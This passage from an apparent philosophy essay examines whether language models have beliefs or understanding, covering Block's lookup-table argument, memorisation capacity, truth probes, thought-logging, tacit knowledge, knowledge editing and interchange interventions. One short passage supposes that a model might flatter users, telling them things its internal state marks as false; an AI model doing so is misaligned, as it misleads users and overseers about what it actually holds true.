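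This does not refute Block, because a physically impossible machine can still be a counterexample to a definition. Shieber instead asks whether we can infer from a pass that a machine is intelligent, which is the more useful question for anyone who has to judge an actual machine. In a shorter version of the argument, Shieber accepts that intelligence logically requires more than good behaviour in the test, but argues that the test can reveal whether the rest is there. If a machine converses well for five minutes on any subject we choose, we can be sure that it is not looking up every reply in a complete table.

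Some uses of Block's argument therefore go too far. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) cites the table to argue that no behavioural test can distinguish a system that reasons from one that has memorised the answers. This is true for adding two numbers below 100, where the table needs only 10,000 entries, but not for open conversation with any machine that could exist.

But Shieber's defence of the test doesn't support behaviourism, because it relies on a claim about the machine's inner workings. He treats a pass as good evidence because it indicates that the machine produces its replies from something far smaller than a list of them. Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence should include this condition, making intelligence the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion in the amount of searching. Block replied that this gives in to psychologism,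 since it is a condition on processing. He also thought the condition was ambiguous. It could mean that the system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, in which case some version of his machine might qualify, or that it has to avoid the explosion altogether, in which case human brains might fail to qualify.

### Two attempts to answer Block directly

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If he is right, the example supports a form of behaviourism.

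The machine that Block first describes has faults of this kind. Its replies depend only on what the interrogator has typed, so if someone puts a cup in front of it and asks what colour the cup is, it gives the same reply whether the cup is red or blue. It also cannot reply after an hour. Block's robot avoids the first fault because it has stored responses to pictures as well as words. On the time limit, Block points out that people die too, and nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. A behaviourist might answer that people could go on for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired or bored. But that answer separates memory and motivation from the ability to use language, and so describes the mind's inner parts. Ben-Yami's reply therefore works against the typing machine, but to extend it to the robot he would have to identify something the robot does wrong within its allotted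 time.

McDermott denies that the table is obviously unintelligent. He assumes that a computer program could accurately model Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. The program reads a sentence, updates its store of beliefs, replies and starts again. Programmers often speed up a program by working out some of its results in advance, and McDermott does this without limit. He replaces the step "read a sentence and react" with a separate branch for each sentence the interrogator might type, and works out the reaction in each branch beforehand. He then does the same for each sentence that could follow. The process ends because the test lasts only an hour, and the result is Block's table. No stage changes the program's abilities, so McDermott asks when it lost its beliefs, if it had any to begin with.

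The lack of a clear point at which something was lost does not show that nothing was lost, since a man can go bald one hair at a time. McDermott's procedure also preserves less than he suggests. We could make the table of 10,000 sums in the same way, by running the carrying device on every pair and writing down the results. The table would give the same answers as the device but would have no register for us to hold at 0. Similarly, the program's store of beliefs helps to produce its replies, but McDermott says that the finished table no longer needs that store.

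His own paper raises a further difficulty. He rules out tables made by actors who improvise every conversation in advance, because the interrogator would really be talking to the actors after a delay. But working out the program's reaction to every sentence in advance amounts to running the program on every conversation. If the program thinks, it did so while the table was being made, and the table only plays back the results.

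McDermott does establish the weaker claim that, to know a machine is only looking things up, we need to know how it gets from one point in a conversation to the next. A diagram of all the conversations a machine could have in an hour looks like a giant table, but such a diagram exists for any machine, including one that works in a rich and intelligent way.

### Could a language model be such a table?

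The size calculation applies to language models if we know how much they can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no general rule could help a model predict it. They measured how much a trained model's predictions shortened the code needed to record the strings. As they added training strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's storage capacity.

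The result was about 3.6 bits per parameter, a parameter being a number that training sets. The average was 3.51 bits for models with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 for models with 32-bit parameters. These models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion, but used them to test how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data. They regard the figure as a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. The figure also varies with the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for networks trained on random labels.

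These differences hardly matter here. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or 450 gigabytes. Since 3.6 × 10¹² is about 2⁴², a complete table of likely English would be too big for the model after about 42 characters, or eight words, even at one bit per entry. A model a thousand times larger could hold a table for text only two words longer, so no language model can be Block's machine.

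A large model also cannot hold most of its training text word for word. Morris and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for about one bit per 500 tokens. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they ran out of room. With more text, the models memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text they had never seen. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model short of space has to store what its examples have in common. With enough training text, their models could complete training passages about as often as unseen ones, so completing a passage correctly does not prove that a model memorised it.

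These calculations don't rule out a hybrid that Block suggested, which combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a "bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. The calculations count everything an interrogator could say, but real interrogators say only a tiny part of that and, as Jones and Bergen found, often make small talk. A model could store replies to thousands of common remarks and use shortcuts for many others. It would lack the capacity that Block defined, since it would fail on some questions, but a finite test might not include any of them.

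McDermott objects that nobody has shown how a few tricks could make the table small enough. Suppose the interrogator says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine for the name. A pure table needs a separate copy of the rest of the conversation for every possible name, whereas a program can store the name and use a single copy. But storing a name is ordinary programming, and if someone added enough such devices for a machine to converse for an hour, it would no longer be obvious that they were only tricks. Language models have since passed five-minute and 15-minute tests with far too little memory for a table, so they must produce replies in some compact way.

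A system may produce its behaviour in the way this view requires and still rely on a lot of stored material, as some human competence does. A child who can add long numbers has memorised the 100 sums of two single digits and learned a rule for carrying. This mixture of stored cases and a procedure works for numbers of any length.

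## The view that belief requires an internal representation

An examiner can use Block's argument to disqualify a system, but not to show that a system thinks or believes anything. In *The Language of Thought* (1975) and *Psychosemantics* (1987), the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed what an examiner should look for. On his view, a woman who believes that Paris is in France has an inner state with that meaning, which helps to cause what she says and does. If she only supposes it for the sake of argument, her inner state has the same meaning but a different causal role.

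Philosophers sometimes picture the roles of belief and desire as boxes in the head. If a woman has "Paris is in France" in her belief box and "I visit Paris" in her desire box, the two together cause her to look up trains to France. Reasoning is also causal. A state meaning that Paris is in France and another meaning that France is in Europe together cause a third, which means that Paris is in Europe. On this view, testing for belief means finding states with the right content and the right effects.

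Fodor's requirement is stronger than Block's. A system could meet Block's by not looking up its replies, yet still contain no state that means that Paris is in France. To meet Fodor's, an examiner has to find a particular state, work out what it means, and show that it causes behaviour in the way a belief with that meaning would. Block's table fails this test too. The sentence "Paris is in France" may appear on its tape thousands of times, but each copy is only a stored reply, and the machine uses it for nothing except typing it out.

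### Four requirements for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) turn this idea into requirements for language models. They look inside the models partly because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs don't work on them. For example, we can ask a person for the probability x that a claim is true, then pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If she is 90 per cent sure, announcing 0.9 earns her 91 cents on average, while claiming certainty earns her 90 cents. The scheme rewards her for reporting her real confidence, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not want it.

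Proponents of this view look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. Suppose a probe reads this state from the model's activations as a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The table uses invented readings to apply the four requirements to the candidate belief that Paris is in France.

| Requirement | Evidence for | Evidence against |
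|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on matters the model should know about | "Paris is in France" reads 0.95, "Paris is in Italy" reads 0.04, and other familiar facts come out right | True and false sentences get similar readings |
| Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and survive rewording | "Paris is not in France" reads 0.05 and "France contains Paris" reads 0.95 | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both read 0.95 |
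| Uniformity: the same way of reading the tag works for every subject | The probe also works on sentences about numbers and plants | For sentences about numbers, high readings go with falsehoods |
| Use: the model relies on the tag in deciding what to write | When experimenters push the tag towards "false", the model denies that Paris is in France and plans trips there badly | The model's answers stay the same |

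Each requirement comes in degrees, and none is enough alone. "Paris is in France" is true, but also easy to check online and accepted by nearly everyone, so an accurate probe might be detecting either of those properties instead of truth. Some probes have tracked something even less like truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested one kind of probe on sentences containing "not", its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent.

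A more basic objection to requiring accuracy is that beliefs can be false. A model trained on a false atlas might firmly believe that Paris is in Italy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but reasonableness is much harder to test, and true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds. They therefore require accuracy only where a model ought to have true beliefs. Accuracy is therefore a good guide for finding the tag in ordinary models, but a poor definition of belief.

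We can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the readings for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. We can also test combinations of sentences. If "Paris is in France" reads 0.95 and "Proust was a French author" reads 0.90, the two joined by "and" should read between 0.85 and 0.90. But coherence doesn't show that the readings track truth, because a tag for "true according to this novel" could be just as coherent.

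Uniformity would let us use the probe on questions whose answers we don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, since it concerns how useful the tag is to us. If a model kept track of truth one way for cities and another for numbers, they would say it had beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. They cite weak evidence that current models are like this, from an experiment by Marks and Tegmark in which truth had different signatures in positive and negative statements about cities.

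Use is the hardest requirement to test, because what a belief makes someone do depends on what she wants. An honest guide and a swindler both benefit from knowing where Paris is, but they tell tourists different things. A first test is to alter the model's tag for "Paris is in France" and see whether it still calls the sentence true, but a state that only controlled the word "true" would pass. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest tasks in which the belief matters only indirectly. A model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day should choose the umbrella. If someone alters its tag for "umbrellas help keep people dry", it might choose the newspaper.

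### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023) deals with simpler representations, such as a model's record that a word is plural. As Herrmann and Levinstein report them, her criteria for representation are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. For example, after the word "people", a pattern of activations should carry the information that the subject is plural. The model should use this pattern to choose the next word, so that changing it to the singular pattern makes "is" more likely and "are" less likely. It must also be possible for the model to misrepresent the subject, as it would if the singular pattern occurred after "people".

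Harding's last criterion, misrepresentation, separates representations from signs. Smoke carries information about fire, but smoke from a theatre's smoke machine doesn't misrepresent anything. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because anything that tags sentences as true or false can attach the wrong tag. Their accuracy criterion corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and both lists include use. Harding's list has no counterpart to coherence or uniformity, because a plural marker has no negation to be consistent with and doesn't have to work for sentences on every subject.

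### Representations and dispositions to act

A state could meet all of Harding's criteria without being a belief, since no one would call a model's record of plurals a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein therefore ask both whether language models have internal representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

Goldstein and Levinstein collect conditions for representation from several philosophical theories and argue that language models meet all of them. To represent where Paris is, a state must carry information about the city's location, affect what the model writes, and take part in something like ordinary reasoning. The model's states for different cities must also be related to one another as the cities are on a map, and training must have favoured the state because it tracked the location. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the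 evidence for representation as strong, though they acknowledge that some experiments have found a patchwork of narrow rules where others had found a model of the world, and that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some of the conditions to a small degree.

They are less confident about action. According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. On this account, nothing without desires can have beliefs, and a state that only helped a model complete sentences about Paris would not be a belief.

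Producing text may not give a model enough ways to act. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also point to coding agents, which are language models with access to files and other tools. These agents divide a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Coding agents have also weakened Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 claim that models don't engage in long-term planning. But the user sets an agent's goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

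Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a request can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. One possible reply, similar to Chalmers's account of a model's characters, is that each conversation creates a new agent. Another is that the model always wants to please the user, and says different things to different people without believing all of them. The second reply needs independent support, because almost any inconsistency could be explained as flattery. It would have such support if a model's tag for "Paris is in France" stayed at "true" while the model told a user the opposite.

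They conclude that the evidence about action is inconclusive, and that the question is easier for people who think beliefs are inner states, since researchers can inspect everything inside a network. But instability is a problem for this view too. If the internal state that represents "Paris is in France" guides behaviour when a request is worded one way but not another, it may not play the role of a belief.

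### A log of thoughts

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious goal than finding one belief at a time. A thought-logging system would take a full description of what is happening inside an AI system and list its beliefs, goals, intentions and degrees of confidence as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log would have to be selective, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from it, such as that either Paris is in France or pigs can fly.

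Such a log has to record more than which concepts are active, because "kill" and "humans" occur in both "kill humans" and "don't kill humans". It also has to record the system's attitude, because a system that expects an earthquake is very different from one that wants an earthquake, although both represent the same event.

Activations are only numbers, so the logging system needs a theory of which states have which contents, and which of them are beliefs rather than goals. Philosophers call this a psychosemantic theory. Many such theories rely on information, use or both. On an information theory, a state represents whatever it correlates with under suitable conditions, while on a use theory, what it represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to.

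Neither information theories nor use theories fully explain what an internal state represents. Suppose a state responds to both zebras and mules painted with stripes. Going by the correlation alone, it seems to mean "zebra or painted mule", so it is never wrong about the mules. Fodor proposed that the mules trigger the state only because zebras do, and not the other way round, so the state means "zebra" and its response to a painted mule is an error. Information theories have more trouble with abstract ideas like democracy, which don't cause a distinctive sensation or signal. Use theories handle these better, but often leave several contents equally possible. Many theories also hold that content depends on a system's surroundings. If they are right, a complete record of the system's inner states might not be enough to establish what those states represent.

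Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete theory and expects the project to take decades. Current methods produce only fragments of a log. A probe must be trained on sentences whose truth we already know, it finds only what its makers chose to look for, and it doesn't obviously extend to goals. Chalmers also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. Like his quasi-beliefs, these attitudes let researchers start work without settling whether machines have minds.

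### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use internal evidence to distinguish three kinds of understanding. They take understanding something to be grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear, such as "Paris", "the French capital" and a photograph of the Eiffel Tower. State-of-the-world understanding connects different things that happen to be related, such as Paris and France. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule, as the carrying device does for addition and the table of 10,000 sums does not.

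Each kind requires different evidence. For a concept, Beckmann and Queloz require an internal feature that responds to the thing in many forms, responds more strongly to it than to anything else, and affects what the model does. Their main example is a Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes, but a setting that extreme is weaker evidence of what the feature does in an ordinary answer.

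To tell whether a model knows a fact, they look for a learned connection through which one feature, such as the one for the bridge, activates another, such as the one for being in San Francisco. To know a changing situation, the model must also keep its internal record up to date. Their example is a small network that was trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello and appears to track the pieces on a board it has never seen.

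A sceptic may object that being able to read something from a system doesn't show that the system represents it. You can work out the position of the jet streams from a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the Othello network's record of the board is in a simple form, that its layout seems to mirror the board, and that altering it changes the network's moves to suit the altered position. The last point is the most important, because without it the record could have no effect on the network's moves, like the lamp on the table device.

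The sign that a model has grasped a principle is a compact mechanism that replaces many memorised cases. Beckmann and Queloz stress that such mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones in the same model. The Othello network, for instance, seems to rely less on its internal representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules may be enough. Finding the mechanism therefore doesn't show that the model used it for a particular answer.

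### Does looking inside come too late?

Cappelen and Dever reject this whole approach to finding minds. They respond to the objection that ChatGPT lacks internal representations by claiming that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour, can't help us discover a language model's mental states.

They rely on everyday observations, such as "it answered my question", which suggests an argument for this claim. A description of the machinery cannot overturn such an observation, just as a list of pigments cannot show that a van Gogh isn't art. Nor can a sceptic settle the matter by saying that word prediction explains everything the system does. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has accepted that the system understands them. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that the system lacks this understanding, which is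 what needed to be proved.

On this way of thinking, researchers also cannot observe a belief just by examining a model's internal workings. They call a pattern of activations "the belief that Paris is in France" because it occurs with sentences they already understand, and because changing it alters outputs they already count as answers. They must therefore have recognised the model's mental states from its behaviour before they could label anything inside it.

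The best reply is that a method can depend on behaviour at first and later provide evidence that behaviour doesn't. People first judged temperature by touch, but once they had checked thermometers against ice and boiling water, they could use them to correct those judgements. Similarly, researchers could develop a probe on cases where everyone agrees about what a model believes, then use it where the model's behaviour is ambiguous. If a model writes that Paris is in Italy, it may be mistaken, lying or playing a part. If the probe classified "Paris is in France" as true, that would be evidence that the model isn't mistaken.

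This reply works only if the probe remains reliable in the new cases, as uniformity requires. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that current probes achieve this, but that gives no reason to think we could learn nothing about mental states from better ones.

### Does the inner state matter, or only what it does?

Interpretivists, who hold that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that attributing beliefs explains well, raise a different objection. They can accept inner states as useful evidence, but they say that a state counts as a belief only because of the behaviour it supports. Suppose the same pattern of activations occurs in two networks whenever a text implies that Paris is in France. In one network, the pattern guides travel advice, answers to geography questions and corrections of other people's mistakes. In the other, it affects only the choice between two spellings of a word. Because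 the pattern affects the networks' behaviour so differently, only the first can plausibly be said to believe that Paris is in France.

On Fodor's view, too, a belief must have the right effects. Herrmann and Levinstein include use among their requirements for the same reason, and Chalmers thinks that part of being a belief is probably leading to actions that would satisfy one's desires. The remaining dispute is whether a system that behaves in the right way also needs a separate inner state for each thing it believes.

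Dennett gave an example against this view in a review of *The Language of Thought*. A programmer said of a rival's chess program that it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful because opponents could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nothing in the program represented that proposition, and the tendency arose from many parts working together.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* that a system must represent the things it reasons about but need not represent the rules it follows, and the chess program did represent the positions of the pieces. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes a failed search harder to interpret. An examiner who finds no state for "get the queen out early" cannot conclude from this alone that the program doesn't believe it. The examiner also has to show that the program would need to reason about bringing the queen out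 early, and not merely tend to do it.

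## The view that causal structure decides between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour

Fodor's distinction leaves open how to tell which rule a system follows when it doesn't represent the rule, since two different rules can produce the same behaviour. A clerk who adds three numbers gets the same total whether she starts with the first two or the last two, so her totals don't show which she did. Some philosophers hold that we can still tell such hypotheses apart, because they involve different inner causes of the behaviour, and experiments can test claims about causes. The idea grew out of a dispute about grammar.

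### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagines two groups of Danish schoolboys who learn English from different grammars, one modelled on the Latin grammarians and the other a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposes that the two grammars allow the same infinite set of sentences. Both therefore fit what every boy says, in that they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Guiding is a matter of cause and effect, and Quine counts a rule as guiding someone only if that person knows the rule and can state it.

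Most native speakers of English cannot state the rules they follow. Noam Chomsky and his followers held that speakers still have one system of rules implicitly in mind, so one of two grammars can be right and the other wrong even if they allow the same sentences. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides "Mary saw John" into "Mary saw" and "John", while the other divides it into "Mary" and "saw John". Asking speakers which parts are the real ones doesn't help, because we don't yet have a test for what "real" means here and so don't understand our own question. Asking whether the sentence is good English doesn't help either, because both grammars allow it.

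Quine said that talk of implicit guidance must be connected to other things speakers are disposed to do, such as accepting some transformations or inferences and not others. For example, English speakers accept "Mary saw John, and so did Bill", where "so did" stands in for "saw John", which is some reason to treat "saw John" as a unit. Quine did not claim that evidence was impossible, and his challenge here is narrower than his thesis that translation is indeterminate.

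Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, point out that Quine's challenge can be read as asking either how there could be evidence for one grammar over the other or whether there actually is any. If people wrote down one of the grammars under hypnosis, we would have evidence for it, but imagining this answers only the first question. Johnson and Lepore think Quine was asking the second, which is harder.

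### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans answered the challenge in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981) with the help of a tiny language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and every sentence consists of one of each, so there are 100 sentences. The name *a* stands for John and *b* for Harry. The predicate *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald. Martin Davies later refined Evans's answer by comparing three theories of what a speaker of this language knows:

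- The list theory has 100 axioms, or basic statements, one for each sentence. One of them is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald.
- The word theory has 21. Ten give the bearer of each name, ten state what each predicate applies to, and a rule of combination states that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to the bearer of its name.
- The built-in theory has 20. It has no separate rule, because the axiom for each predicate includes one. The axiom for *F* is that *F* with any name is true if and only if the bearer of that name is bald.

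All three theories assign the same meanings to the 100 sentences, so a speaker's judgements about those meanings fit all of them equally well. Evans looked instead at the inner states that produce the judgements. Wright (1986) explains in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* that, on the list theory, a speaker has 100 separate states. Evans counted 20 on the word theory. Two of these help to cause the speaker's reaction to any one sentence, and each of the 20 helps to cause her reactions to ten sentences.

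These differences should show when a speaker's abilities change. Suppose she has learned the ten sentences that contain *a* and the ten that contain *F*. *Fa* is in both groups, so she has learned 19 sentences, which together contain every word of the language. She should understand the other 81 the first time she hears them if she has a state for each word, but none of them if she has a state for each sentence. The table sets out this prediction and three others.

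| Change in the speaker | List theory | Word theory | Built-in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has learned the 19 sentences with *a* or *F* | She understands none of the other 81 | She understands all 81 | She understands all 81 |
| An injury destroys one of her states | She loses one sentence | She can lose all ten sentences with *a* | She can lose all ten sentences with *a* |
| She learns from *Fa* that *a* now stands for Jack | She revises *Fa* only | She revises all ten sentences with *a* | She revises all ten sentences with *a* |
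| She learns from *Fa* and *Fb* that putting a name and a predicate together now denies what it used to assert | She revises *Fa* and *Fb* only | She can revise all 100 sentences | She revises the ten sentences with *F* |

The first three changes separate the list theory from the other two, but only the last can separate the word theory from the built-in theory, and only if the speaker revises a hundred sentences at once. That would be strong evidence for a separate rule, because a speaker without one would have to revise each predicate in turn. Ten revised sentences would fit either theory, because a speaker with a separate rule might decide that *F* now means "is not bald" and leave the rule alone.

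The last row also answers an objection from Wright. Evans's 20 states correspond to the names and predicates, and none corresponds to the rule for combining them. Wright complained that the rule therefore describes nothing in the speaker, even though the theory needs it. Davies's comparison gives the rule a state of its own, and a change in that state would affect every sentence in the language.

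### Why loss can mislead

Davies had another reason for adding revision to the evidence. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts his example of a speaker who works from the list of 100 sentences but stores their meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two kinds of nutrient keep the cells alive. If one kind flows along the rows, which correspond to names, and the other down the columns, which correspond to predicates, then a speaker whose supply to the row for *a* fails loses exactly the ten sentences that contain *a*. The injury makes it look as if she had a state for the name, but the nutrient has nothing to do with what the sentences mean.

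The difference shows when a speaker has to revise what a sentence means. When this speaker learns that *Fa* is now about Jack, she rewrites only that sentence's cell and still takes the other nine sentences containing *a* to be about John.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* discusses the possibility of a similar trick for revision, a mechanism that rewrites the whole row whenever one cell in it changes. That mechanism would have to pass the information that the bearer is now Jack to each of the ten cells. It would then be a single state that carries information about the bearer of *a* and that the speaker uses to understand all ten sentences, which is what Evans and Davies were looking for.

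### Causes as things we could change

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) gives an account of causation that suits this approach. On his account, one state causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. The intervention must affect the second state only through the first. A barometer's reading usually falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the storm.

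In these terms, the claim that one state underlies the speaker's understanding of all ten sentences with *a* means that changing this state would change how the speaker understands all ten. This partly meets Quine's demand for a link with behaviour, but the behaviour is what the speaker would do after an intervention that perhaps nobody can carry out on a person. We usually have to rely on changes caused by lessons or injuries, and injuries rarely affect only one state.

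Woodward's "Causation in Biology" (2010) adds a distinction between causes that work like a radio's on-off switch and causes that work like its tuning dial. Both affect what we hear, but each position of the dial brings in a different station. The problem with the nutrient is that it works like the switch. Cutting off the supply removes ten sentences, but no amount of the nutrient would make them about Jack. A state that stands for the bearer of *a* works like the dial, because setting it differently would give the ten sentences different meanings.

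### Learning, loss and revision in networks

With neural networks, researchers can produce all three kinds of change themselves. For learning, they can leave some combinations out of the training data and track how the network handles them. In "Grokking" (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with half the entries missing. One network answered nearly all the entries it had seen correctly within 1,000 training steps, but needed almost a million steps to answer the missing ones correctly. Early in training it behaved as the list theory predicts, and by the end as if it had found a rule.

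To test for loss, researchers disable a component, often by setting its activations to zero, and record which answers become wrong. If all the answers about one subject fail together, they probably have a common cause, though the nutrient example shows the need for care in identifying it. If the answers stay correct, they may still have a common cause that has a backup, as in the adding networks that Quirke and colleagues studied.

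To test for revision, researchers change a stored fact and see what else changes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, uses such work to argue that language models can have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. In her main example, Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) disrupted a model's activations so that it could no longer complete a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", then restored the activations a few at a time until the right answer came back. This pointed to certain middle layers, where a subject seems to act as a key that retrieves facts about it. They then altered the weights there so that the key for the Eiffel Tower retrieved Rome. The edited model also gave the new location when the prompt was worded differently.

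Budding argues that a single causal process therefore produces many sentences about where the tower is. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would have left the others unchanged. Davies himself had denied that neural networks of this general type could have tacit knowledge. The pattern of activations for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought the two phrases had no common property that could set off the same process. Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar, since language models give similar patterns to words with similar meanings and seem to process them in similar ways.

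### When an edit does not spread

A model could pass the test of rewording and still fail to connect the new fact with anything else. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested whether an edit spreads to the facts that depend on it. If Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, his league and country of residence may change as well, while his date of birth stays the same. They compiled 5,000 edits with questions about such consequences and tried three editing methods on five language models. The methods were good at changing the chosen fact but often failed to change what followed from it, though larger models did better.

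*SUIT* (2025) reports newer results on 100 of these edits, all about well-known subjects. It compares the editing method SUIT with two others, AlphaEdit and MEMIT. In the table's examples, which come from Cohen and colleagues, an edit has given the musician Prince a new brother. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| What the question tests | Example | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
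| Another name for the subject | Who are Prince Roger Nelson's siblings? | 100 | 100 | 13 |
| Older facts of the same kind | Is Tyka Nelson still his sister? | 100 | 100 | 7 |
| Facts of other kinds | Who is Prince's mother? | 60 | 50 | 22 |
| Logical consequences | Is Prince the new brother's sibling? | 21 | 26 | 19 |
| Facts about the new brother | What do Prince's siblings do for a living? | 48 | 50 | 26 |
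| An indirect route to the subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MEMIT's results are hard to interpret because it usually failed even when the question only used another name for the subject. The other two methods passed that test every time, so they altered something that controls answers about Prince under either name. But the change had no effect when a question identified Prince through his record company, and it seldom carried over to questions asked in the opposite direction, from the brother to Prince.

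The zeros do not prove that the models stored each answer separately. Methods of this kind change what a model retrieves when it reads the subject's name, and the question about Paisley Park Records does not name Prince. The model may work out who founded the company only after the point where it would have retrieved his siblings' names. If so, its answers to questions that name Prince do have a common cause, but that cause affects fewer answers than a person's belief about Prince would.

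The scores also depend on how the model is given the new fact. When Cohen and colleagues stated the fact in the prompt without changing the weights, the models did better than with any of the three editing methods, though far from perfectly. The models could therefore draw some of these consequences from a fact in the prompt, and part of the failure comes from how the editing methods insert the fact.

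### Swapping states between runs

An edit to the weights is a rough instrument, since it lasts for every later question and may damage facts that it should have left alone. In "Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks" (2021), Atticus Geiger and colleagues describe a more precise test that changes activations during a single run. The examiner first writes down a hypothesis about the procedure that the network follows. For a network that adds three numbers, it might be:

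s = a + b

output = s + c

The examiner then picks a place in the network that might hold s, such as a group of units in one layer, and runs the network on two problems, say (2 + 3) + 4 = 9 and (6 + 1) + 5 = 12. In an interchange intervention, the examiner records the activations at the chosen place during the second problem, then runs the first problem again with those activations replacing the originals and the rest of the network running as usual. If the hypothesis is right, s is now 7 while c is still 4, so the network should output 11. That is the wrong answer to both problems, and it would be odd for the network to produce it unless the chosen place did something like what the hypothesis claims.

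Other hypotheses about the same place predict different outputs. If the network adds the last two numbers first and the place holds b + c, the swap puts 6 there and the output is 2 + 6 = 8. If the place holds only a, the output is 6 + 3 + 4 = 13. If the place holds the total, the output is 12, and if the network does not use what the place holds, the output stays at 9. The procedures (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) give the same total for every input, just as Quine's two grammars allow the same sentences, but the swap can show whether the chosen place holds the sum of the first two numbers or of the last two.

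A hypothesis is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched to places in the network so that intervening on those places always has the results the hypothesis predicts. Researchers can rarely try every case, so they report the share of interventions that give the predicted output. Dalton's attempts to switch the carry in Olmo-3, most of which failed, were tests of this kind.

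Even a perfect score doesn't establish that the network has already done the addition at the place tested. If that place held 6 and 1 separately, the output would still be 11, provided that later layers did the addition. To distinguish these cases, the examiner can check whether the activations there are the same for 2 + 3 as for 4 + 1. More generally, there are proofs that several algorithms can fit the same interventions.

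The method has separated rival hypotheses about a real language model. In "Interpretability at Scale" (2023), Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues asked Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights, whether a price lay between two limits. A model could compare the price with each limit, or it could find the midpoint between the limits and check that the price is no further from it than they are. With limits of $3 and $9, a price of $8 passes the first check because it is more than $3 and less than $9, and the second because it is $2 from the midpoint of $6, while the limits are $3 from it. The two procedures always give the same answer, so Alpaca's answers alone could not favour either hypothesis. The results of the swaps matched comparison with the limits considerably better than use of the midpoint.

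### Does the right causal structure amount to knowledge?

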